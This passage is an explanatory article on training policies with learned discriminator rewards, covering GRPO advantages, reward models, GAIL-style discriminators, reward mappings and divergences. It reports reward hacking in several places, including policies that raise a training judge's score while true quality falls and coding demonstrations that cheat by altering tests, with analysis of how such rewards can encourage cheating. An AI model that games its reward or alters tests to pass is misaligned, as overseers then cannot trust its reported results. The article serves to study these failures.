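# Learned discriminators as rewards in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

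## What does it mean to train a policy on a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning improves a model that already works to some degree, such as a chatbot or a robot controller. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against tests. For many others, nobody can write such a program, so engineers train a second model to score outputs. Often this second model is a *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish between two classes of output, either good and bad outputs or reference examples and the first model's own attempts. A reward computed from a trained model's output is a *learned reward*.

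The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to answers given a prompt, and a robot's policy assigns probabilities to movements given its sensor readings. A robot may receive a reward after every movement or only at the end of an attempt. A language model usually receives one reward, after it completes its answer.

### How a score changes the policy

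Most of the methods in this field descend from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In its simplest form, for one input $x$ and one output $y$ that the policy has sampled, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters (its adjustable numbers), $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives output $y$ for input $x$, $R$ for the reward, $\alpha$ for a small step size and $b$ for a baseline, roughly the expected reward. Moving the parameters a small step along the gradient of the log-probability makes $y$ more likely. The update makes $y$ more likely when the *advantage*, $R - b$, is positive and less likely when it is negative.

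Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not change the average update, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains. The baseline does not depend on which output the policy chose, so its contribution to the average update is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all output probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A good baseline also reduces the noise around the average update.

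Taking many such steps on the same batch of samples often produces destructively large changes to the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which clips the objective to limit these changes. Once an output's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, the clipping removes the incentive to push it further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39.

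PPO normally trains a further network, about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method for language models, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline is their average reward. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is that answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose the policy writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is correct. The table works out the advantages twice, once with a program that checks the answer and once with invented scores from a discriminator.

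| Answer | Correct? | Program's reward | Advantage | Discriminator's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 0.9 | +1.46 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | +0.37 |
| 3 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.73 |
| 4 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −1.10 |

The second answer is wrong, but its score of 0.6 beats the group average of 0.5, so training on the discriminator makes that wrong answer more likely. (These figures divide the squared deviations by four when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by three, the other common convention, turns the program's advantages into +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and how varied the rewards are.)

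The formula also discards the scale of the scores. If the discriminator had returned 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, the advantages would be the same, even though it would have rated all four answers as almost certainly bad. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Yes-or-no checks often produce such ties on very hard or very easy prompts, while graded scores rarely do.

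Dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages to prompts whose answers vary little in correctness, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If only one of 16 answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas if eight are correct, each of them gets 1. Some researchers therefore drop the division, but this gives less weight to hard prompts with rare successes, which are arguably where the policy has most to learn.

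### Where the reward enters

Written out, the training loop has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts (or starting situations, for a robot).
2. Sample one or more outputs for each from the current policy.
3. Compute a reward for each output.
4. Turn the rewards into advantages.
5. Update the policy, and go back to the start.

Only step 3 depends on the goal of the task. It produces the reward, a number that multiplies the gradient of the policy's own log-probabilities. The update never differentiates the reward itself, so the scorer can be a unit test, a person, a small neural network or somebody else's language model. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a proprietary model, as the scorer in one experiment. Haiku saw a real research abstract next to a generated one and picked the one it judged to be real. The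 policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain that once a model supplies the reward, training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any algorithm that suits the domain can be used. However, if the reward model keeps learning, the same output can earn different rewards at different times. They chose policy-gradient methods because those had worked with changing rewards before.

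The swap is easy, but steps 4 and 5 cannot distinguish a deserved reward from a mistaken one. As *DeepSeekMath* observes, these algorithms rely fully on the reward signal they receive, and even PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, contains roughly 20% wrong labels.

### Kinds of reward

The *true reward* is the score the designer intends, such as whether the robot did the task or whether the answer is correct. Often nobody can compute it at the scale of training. An *environment reward* comes from the environment or simulator, for instance from the position and speed of a simulated robot. Robotics papers usually treat it as the true reward, which makes it possible to measure how much worse a policy does when trained on a different reward.

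The counterpart for language models is the *verifiable reward*, a score from a program such as an answer check or a set of unit tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on these scores. Even a verifiable reward can fail to capture what its designers intended, because a program that checks only the final number also accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

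Learned rewards have different names depending on what the scoring model is and how it was trained. A *success classifier* is a discriminator trained on examples of finished and unfinished tasks. A *reward model* gives an output a scalar score and is usually trained on pairs of outputs in which a person or another model has marked the better one. A *judge* is a language model used as a discriminator or grader.

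The terms "reward model", "discriminator" and "judge" overlap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models, one trained for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and the other for safety on responses, labelled safe or unsafe, to 106,000 prompts. The safety model is also a discriminator, because it was trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. In the main method of Bou and colleagues, the scorer is both a judge and a discriminator. It is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single token, A for "reference" or B for "generated". The reward is the probability it gives to A.

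### When the true reward is missing

Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear how to calculate from camera pixels whether a table is clean. A robot trained on a simpler substitute often maximises that reward and leaves the table dirty. Recognising a clean table is much easier than writing a formula for one, and a success classifier can learn to do it from pictures of clean and dirty tables.

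Writing has the same problem. A program can check a multiple-choice answer but not whether an essay is helpful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs and partial credit as other cases without an exact checker. Bou and colleagues studied a task in which the policy is given only the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and has to write a plausible abstract. Real abstracts are plentiful and an expert can recognise a good one, but nobody has a reliable formula for scoring them.

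Accuracy on a held-out test set, the usual basis for choosing a classifier, is not enough for choosing the replacement scorer. As Liu writes in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, "rewards are optimized, not just predicted". The test set contains outputs collected before training. During training, the policy moves towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including any outputs it overrates, even if the test set had no examples like them.

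The number of answers sampled in training makes this worse. The first-stage model in *DeepSeek-R1* wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A scorer that wrongly rewarded one answer in a thousand would give more than 5,000 mistaken rewards over that run, even if the policy never changed. Because training does change the policy, each mistaken reward would also make similar answers more common.

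A judge that scores well on tests can still be a poor reward for training. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), from a language model project for Indian languages, scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, while a 235-billion-parameter judge scored 87.3. Yet training a policy against the higher-scoring judge made the policy less likely to answer in the requested language. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more general version of this problem with ordinary judges. As training went on, the policy's reward from the training judge kept rising while its reward from a stronger "gold-standard" judge began to fall. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises the computed reward without raising the true one.

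### A short history

Researchers had inferred rewards from demonstrations since around 2000, but the methods were slow because many of them solved a full reinforcement learning problem at each step of learning the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoided this. Its learner had only recordings of an expert, with no reward and no way to ask the expert for more. The method adapted generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a discriminator that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Here the discriminator is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. On simulated physical control tasks, the method beat earlier imitation methods by a wide margin.

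A year later, Christiano and colleagues replaced demonstrations with human preferences. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A reward model learned to predict those choices while the policy trained on its scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. This approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard stage in training chatbots.

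Roboticists began using success classifiers around 2018. These classifiers are attractive because they need only examples of the finished state. Stanford CS 224R's *Learning Rewards*, a lecture from a course on deep reinforcement learning, cites a 2023 experiment by Sharma, Ahmed, Ahmad and Finn that started from 50 demonstrations. A policy trained to copy the demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time. Another policy was trained with rewards from a classifier that used the demonstrations' final frames as examples of success, and it succeeded 62% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the classifier's benefit, since the second policy also got to practise.

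Work on reasoning models then moved away from learned rewards. GRPO is now closely associated with verifiable rewards, but it was first used with a learned one. *DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model on labels from an answer check and also tried retraining it on the policy's new outputs between rounds. Later in 2024, *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The first-stage model in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), trained with rule-based rewards alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the extra resources and complexity of retraining them. It still needed them for subjects such as writing, where it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

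Discriminators that train alongside the policy came back within the year, at first as supplements to another reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) added one to a model that plays chords along with a human musician, to keep the model from earning its task reward with unrealistic music. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) supplemented an exact answer check with a discriminator that grades segments of mathematical reasoning, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by 7.3 points. According to Bou and colleagues, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a discriminator's score by a verifier's output. Bou and colleagues' own method uses no verifier. The discriminator receives only reference answers and the policy's answers, and its probability is the only reward apart from a format check. With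 a large enough discriminator, the policy matched or beat one trained on the verifiable reward in arithmetic, code and chemistry.

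## What is the discriminator trained to tell apart?

A discriminator starts as an ordinary classifier. Engineers collect two sets of outputs, label one set 1 and the other 0, and adjust the discriminator's parameters until its output $D$, a number between 0 and 1, is close to the labels. The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, which is $-\log D$ for an example labelled 1 and $-\log(1-D)$ for an example labelled 0. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. For an example labelled 1, it is about 0.1 when $D = 0.9$ and about 4.6 when $D = 0.01$.

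The meaning of the score depends on which two sets the engineers chose. Four choices are common:

| One set | The other set | A high score means | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished states of a task | Unfinished states | The task looks done | Success classifier |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | The answer is probably correct | Trained verifier |
| Outputs a person preferred | Outputs the person rejected | The output would probably win a comparison | Reward model |
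| Expert or reference outputs | The policy's own outputs | The output is more typical of the references than of the policy | Adversarial discriminator |

### Successes, failures and correct answers

Stanford CS 224R gives the example of a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. The discriminator is trained to tell pictures of the case behind the notebook from pictures of it anywhere else.

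A set of example images can describe a goal with several acceptable outcomes, which a single image cannot. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to put a book on a shelf with several empty slots. Their success images showed the book in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest one. A single goal image would have required it to use the same slot every time.

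Examples of failure are harder to collect than examples of success, because a classifier's score is reliable only for situations like those in its training data, and a robot can get into a great many. According to Singh and colleagues, a classifier trained once, in advance, is safe from exploitation only if its examples of failure cover all the states the robot could reach.

The same method works for question answering if some of the questions have an answer key. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a model produces several answers to each training question about an image, and the task's scoring rule labels each distinct answer as correct or incorrect. A judge then learns to say "yes" or "no" to whether a proposed answer is correct. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". The incorrect examples come from the model itself, so they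 are plausible mistakes of the kind the judge will have to catch. *Beyond Majority Vote* then freezes the judge and adds its score to the reward on new questions. The rest of the reward depends on how many of the policy's samples agree, but a correct answer that few samples give can still earn the highest reward.

### Preferred and rejected outputs

A reward model for preferences classifies pairs of outputs. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, it assigns each output a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

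$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, the cross-entropy for predicting which of two outputs was preferred. If the preferred output scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability of that preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.31. For a clip of robot behaviour, $r$ is the sum of the rewards at each step. When a person ranks several outputs, every pair contributes to the loss.

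The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of those scores leaves it unchanged. This means the loss doesn't set a score above which answers are acceptable. An answer that scores 2 may still be wrong, only less wrong than the answer it was compared with. GRPO can still use these scores because it subtracts the group's average.

How easy such comparisons are to collect may depend on the alternative. Stanford CS 224R teaches that people find it easier to compare two attempts than to rate how good one attempt is. Singh and colleagues argue that comparison is often harder than answering a yes-or-no question about success, especially early in training, when every attempt may be equally bad.

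### Reference outputs and the policy's own

An adversarial discriminator needs no failures, correctness labels or preferences. It needs reference outputs, and the policy supplies the other set. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, the references are pairs of a state and the action an expert took in it. If $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the expert, the discriminator maximises

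$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs from that source. Ho and Ermon themselves label the pairs the other way round, so their policy tries to make $D$ small. Most later work uses the version above, in which a high $D$ means that an output looks like a reference.

GAIL alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy from the expert by both how often they visit each state and what they do there. It can therefore easily detect a policy that copies the expert's actions but drifts into states the expert never visited.

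For language models, a reference is usually a written answer. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) labels answers from a dataset as 1 and the policy's answers as 0, and averages the two losses. Bou and colleagues do much the same with a judge that outputs A or B.

What would a perfect discriminator of this kind output? Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked it out in a few lines. Fix a prompt, and let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{policy}}(y)$ be the probabilities of output $y$ among the references and among the policy's outputs. With equal numbers of each in training, the discriminator maximises

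$$\sum_y \Big[\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)\log D(y) + p_{\text{policy}}(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)\Big]$$

A sufficiently flexible discriminator can choose $D(y)$ separately for each output, so each term can be maximised on its own. Every term has the form $a\log d + b\log(1-d)$. Its derivative, $a/d - b/(1-d)$, is zero at $d = a/(a+b)$, and the function curves downwards, so this point is the maximum. Therefore

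$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y) + p_{\text{policy}}(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{policy}}(y)}$$

The second expression is the discriminator's *logit*, the number a neural network computes before mapping it to the range from 0 to 1. At the optimum, the logit equals the log density ratio, which is positive when an output is more common among the references than from the policy and negative when it is less common.

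### Resemblance and correctness

Neither formula has a term for the quality of the output. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 3 and 4, using each number once. The table shows what a perfect discriminator would output for some invented frequencies.

| Expression | Correct? | Share of references | Share of policy's answers | $D^*$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 × 2 | yes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | +1.10 |
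| 2 × 3 × 4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | +0.69 |
| 3 × (4 × 2) | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 2 + 3 × 4 | no | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −∞ |

A verifier would give the three correct expressions the same score. The discriminator gives the third one 0.20 because it appears four times as often in the policy's outputs as in the references.

If a question has exactly one right answer and every reference is right, an answer matches the references only when it is correct. A perfect discriminator then gives every wrong answer 0, because wrong answers never appear among the references. It gives the right answer $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the policy's accuracy, so the right answer never scores below 0.5. Multiplication is such a case, and it is one of the tasks on which Bou and colleagues matched the performance of training on the verifiable reward.

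A real discriminator still has to recognise the right product, or at least notice when one is implausible. In that experiment, larger judges' scores tracked the size of the numerical error more closely. The training labels came only from reference answers, but the judges didn't have to infer the whole task from them because they also had instructions. The multiplication prompt described a reference as an exact product, and the prompt for a number puzzle like the one above gave the rules for a valid solution.

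Resemblance to the examples is a weaker guide to correctness when many outputs are acceptable and the discriminator can detect some other feature more easily. In one run in *Right in the Right Way*, the only reward came from a discriminator trained on human bug fixes. The policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. The researchers reason that if correctness had been easy to learn from the examples, the discriminator would have served as a verifier and accuracy would have risen. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on short factual answers. It learned to answer briefly but not to produce the right words.

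A different problem is that the policy can learn flaws in the references. According to *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019), one weakness of GAIL is that suboptimal demonstrations lead to a suboptimal policy. The formula for $D^*$ shows why. In one coding experiment in *Right in the Right Way*, 10% of the demonstrations cheated by altering the tests. With those demonstrations, a perfect discriminator that based its score only on whether an answer cheats would give a cheating answer 0.91 if 1% of the policy's answers cheated, and 0.17 if half did. The score would discourage the policy from cheating in more than 10% of its answers, but would encourage it to cheat up to that rate.

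The score also separates the policy's outputs from the references less well as training succeeds. When the two have the same distribution, the two probabilities are equal, so $D^*$ is 1/2 for every output and the logit is 0. Bou and colleagues saw this trend in multiplication, where the judge's accuracy fell towards 0.5 as the policy improved, although its scores still correlated with smaller errors. Low accuracy late in training can therefore mean either that the policy has become good or that the discriminator is too weak to find the remaining differences.

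For the same reason, a discriminator saved at the end of training is a poor reward for a new policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this objection to GAIL and gave the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The formula includes the policy's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is known, so training only has to find $f$. At the optimum, $f$ is the log-probability that the expert would take the action, so $f$ still distinguishes good actions from bad ones when $D$ is 1/2 everywhere.

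### Success examples without failures

Demonstrations show how to do a task, which a success classifier doesn't need and a person sometimes can't provide. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, combined the two approaches. Their method, VICE, trains the discriminator to tell examples of the finished state from states the policy visits. Nobody has to collect failures, because they come from the states the policy currently reaches.

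VICE treats success as an *event* that may or may not happen at each step, and trains the policy to make the event likely. The reward is the log-probability of the event, $\log p(e=1 \mid s,a)$. VICE uses the logarithm because the probability that the event happens at every step is a product of the per-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns this into a sum of rewards, which reinforcement learning can maximise.

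Fu and colleagues distinguish three goals. A designer might want the event to happen at every step (ALL), at a particular step (AT) or at least once (ANY). ALL suits balancing on a unicycle, and ANY suits reaching a destination. Suppose that one attempt has success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three steps, and another has 0.5 at each step. The second attempt is more likely to succeed under ALL (0.125 against 0.009), but the first is more likely to succeed under ANY (0.92 against 0.88). Learning from full demonstrations corresponds to ALL, since it assumes that the expert is succeeding at every step. Under AT or ANY, examples of the successful state are enough.

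VICE's discriminator has the same structure as the one above, with the learned event model in place of $e^f$. The formula includes the probability of an action, but a photograph of a finished task doesn't come with an action, so Singh and colleagues sampled one from the current policy for each success image. They also had the robot ask a person for 25 to 75 labels per real-world run. At regular intervals, it showed the person the recent state with the highest score and asked whether the task was done. If the person said yes, the image joined the success examples. Otherwise, it stayed among the negative examples.

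### Successes labelled as failures

If training labels every visited state 0, it will label successful states as failures once the policy improves enough to reach them. According to Stanford CS 224R, this usually does little harm, because a successful state should still score at least 0.5 if each training batch contains equal numbers of success examples and visited states.

This follows from the formula for $D^*$. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the visited states are successes, distributed like the success examples. A successful state is then $\alpha$ times as common among the visited states as among the examples, so a perfect classifier gives it a score of $1/(1+\alpha)$. This is 0.91 when a tenth of the visited states are successes, 0.67 when half are, and 0.5 when all are. Failures never appear among the success examples, so they score 0. The classifier therefore ranks successes above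 failures, even though the successes among the visited states are labeled as negatives.

The ratio of visited states to success examples affects the size of the score. With nine visited states for every success example, a success scores $1/(1+9\alpha)$, which is 0.18 when half the visited states are successes ($\alpha = 0.5$). Successes still rank above failures, but a rule that accepts only scores above 0.5 would reject every success.

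The guarantee also depends on the policy's successes being as varied as the examples. If the examples show a book equally often in the left and right slots but the policy always succeeds on the left, a book in the left slot scores only 1/3, even in balanced batches. Failures still score lower, but the reduced score for the left slot pushes the policy to try the right one. Whether that is useful depends on whether the designer cares which slot the robot uses.

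*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) corrects for hidden successes in the loss itself. If a share $\eta$ of the unlabelled data are successes, the average loss over that data is $\eta$ times the loss on successes plus $1-\eta$ times the loss on failures. The part due to failures can then be recovered by subtraction:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[-\log(1-D)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[-\log(1-D)]$$

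Every term on the right is available without labelled failures except $\eta$, which has to be guessed. The researchers set it to 0.5 throughout. If the guess is too low, the classifier still treats some successes as failures. If it is too high, the subtraction removes too much and rewards the classifier for ever more extreme confidence on successes.

### What the discriminator receives

A discriminator relies on whatever difference is easiest to detect, which may have nothing to do with the task. For example, modern language models often write hidden reasoning before giving an answer, while the references usually contain only the answer. A discriminator shown both the reasoning and the answer could identify the policy's output by the presence of reasoning alone.

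Bou and colleagues therefore give the judge the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning. An output that breaks the required format might have reasoning in its answer field, so they give it no reward and leave it out of the judge's training data. *Right in the Right Way* likewise strips the reasoning from each bug fix before passing the code to the discriminator.

Researchers also withhold reasoning from judges that compare outputs without any references. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two players exchange a solution, critiques and rebuttals, and the judge reads only their visible responses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* also hides the reasoning from its judge, and controls its length with a separate reward term. That term was difficult to design, and one version that rewarded the shortest reasoning drove the length to zero.

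Smaller cues also need attention. Bou and colleagues put every abstract on a single line with single spaces, so that line breaks can't reveal its origin. For their coding puzzle, the judge receives the proposed expression and a note of whether the policy changed the test file, instead of the files themselves. When a judge compares two outputs, their order can influence the verdict. Bou and colleagues randomise the order, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* puts each output once in each position.

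A *feature map* generalises these precautions. This function $\phi$ converts an output $y$ into a reduced description $z = \phi(y)$, and the discriminator receives only $z$. The derivation of $D^*$ still holds, with probabilities of descriptions replacing those of outputs. The policy then has to match the references only in the features that $\phi$ keeps.

*Right in the Right Way* tested this on story writing. One discriminator took the full stories as input. It relied heavily on their length, and during training the policy's stories swung between long and short. Another discriminator took as input short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by a separate language model. With this discriminator, training was steadier and the policy received a higher reward from the other part of the objective, a judge of story quality.

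A feature map can also remove too much information. Singh and colleagues showed this with a hand-written reward for draping a cloth over a box. The reward depended only on the position of the robot's gripper, and the gripper reached the right place without draping the cloth over the box.

Bou and colleagues argue that a capable judge makes much of this design work unnecessary, because once the policy matches the references in length or formatting, those features no longer help the judge and it has to find deeper differences. Their judges read whole abstracts, and the policy's abstracts became more convincing to outside evaluators. But some of those judges were much larger than the policy, whereas the discriminator that relied too heavily on story length started as a copy of the policy's model. Bou and colleagues varied the judge's size but not what it read, while *Right in the Right Way*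 varied what the discriminator read but not its size, so it remains unclear how large a discriminator has to be to work without a feature map.

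## How is the discriminator's output turned into a reward?

A discriminator's output $D$ is a number between 0 and 1. Most methods pass it through a *reward mapping* before training the policy on it. This is a fixed function that stretches some parts of that range and compresses others. Two mappings can rank outputs in the same order and still produce different policies, because the size of an update depends on how far apart the rewards are. In robotics, where rewards add up over many steps, the sign of the rewards also matters.

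The mappings are easiest to compare as functions of the logit, $x = \log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which is negative when $D$ is below 0.5 and positive when it is above.

| Reward | Used in | $D=0.2$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.8$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | AIRL | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | Reverse KL |
| $\text{softplus}(x) = -\log(1-D)$ | GAIL | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 | Jensen–Shannon |
| $\log D$ | Some variants of GAIL | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 | No standard name |
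| $-x e^{x}$ | FAIRL | 0.35 | 0 | −5.55 | Forward KL |
| $D$ | *Right in the Right Way* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Vincze–Le Cam |

In AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), Fu and colleagues built the policy's own probability into the discriminator, so the reward also contains a bonus for randomness. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) introduces a variant of AIRL called FAIRL. Most papers call $-\log(1-D)$ the GAIL reward, but Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu give $\log D$ as GAIL's.

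### What each mapping minimises

A *divergence* measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places.

With a perfect adversarial discriminator, $x$ equals $\log(p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{policy}})$. The policy's average reward under AIRL's mapping is therefore

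$$\sum_y p_{\text{policy}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{policy}}(y)} = -\text{KL}(p_{\text{policy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

so a policy that maximises this reward minimises the *reverse* KL divergence. This divergence is large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare among the references. It is much more lenient about reference outputs that the policy never produces, so a policy can do fairly well by concentrating on one common kind.

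The same substitution for FAIRL gives $-\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_{\text{policy}})$, the negative of the *forward* KL divergence. This divergence is large when the policy misses outputs that the references contain. Ordinary supervised training on reference answers also minimises it.

GAIL's mapping leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon showed. It compares each distribution with the midpoint $m = (p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{policy}})/2$ and adds the two KL divergences. For the plain probability, the average reward is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\Delta$, where

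$$\Delta = \sum_y \frac{(p_{\text{ref}}(y) - p_{\text{policy}}(y))^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(y) + p_{\text{policy}}(y)}$$

is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. The average reward reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the policy matches the references. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list $\log D$ as minimising a divergence without a name.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu found that matching the states an expert visits, as GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL all do, contributed most to the advantage of adversarial methods over simply copying the expert's actions. They had suspected that the advantage arose because some divergences lead a policy towards one common kind of behaviour.

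These derivations give the average reward when the discriminator is optimal for the current policy, but a policy update holds the scores fixed while it changes the policy. Differentiating the divergences shows that for $x$, the update still follows the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. For $-\log(1-D)$, the average reward contains only one of the two terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{policy}} \,\|\, m)$, but the update follows the gradient of the full divergence. For $D$, the update follows the gradient of the other term, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, m)$, instead of the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. The difference is mostly technical, because in each case the target is still a policy that matches the references.

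The problem is more serious for FAIRL. In the earlier example of making 24 from 2, 3 and 4, the correct expression 4 × 3 × 2 was three times as common among the references as among the policy's answers. FAIRL's mapping gives it a reward of −3.30, but gives 0 to the wrong expression 2 + 3 × 4, which never appeared among the references. The policy's average reward is −0.61, so an update makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct answer less likely.

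Chirra and colleagues report that Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu argued that the shape of the FAIRL reward makes a policy spread out until it covers the expert's behaviour. FAIRL has performed poorly in later comparisons. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks while varying dozens of design choices. FAIRL did so much worse than the other mappings in their first experiment that they left it out of the main one. Clipping very large rewards helped it considerably, so they suspected that the exponential term was causing the problem.

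### Why the sign matters

Suppose a simulated robot has to walk for 1,000 steps, and the episode ends early if it falls. With $\log D$ as the reward, a policy that matches the expert perfectly has $D = 0.5$ at every step and receives a total of $1{,}000 \times \log 0.5 \approx -693$. A policy that has $D = 0.2$ but falls after ten steps receives $10 \times \log 0.2 \approx -16$. Because the reward is negative at every step, the robot gets a higher total by falling early than by walking like the expert.

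An all-positive reward has the opposite problem. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrated it with an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, returns to state 1, and only then makes its way to the goal. A perfect discriminator between the two gives these scores:

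| Move | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 to goal | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 0 |

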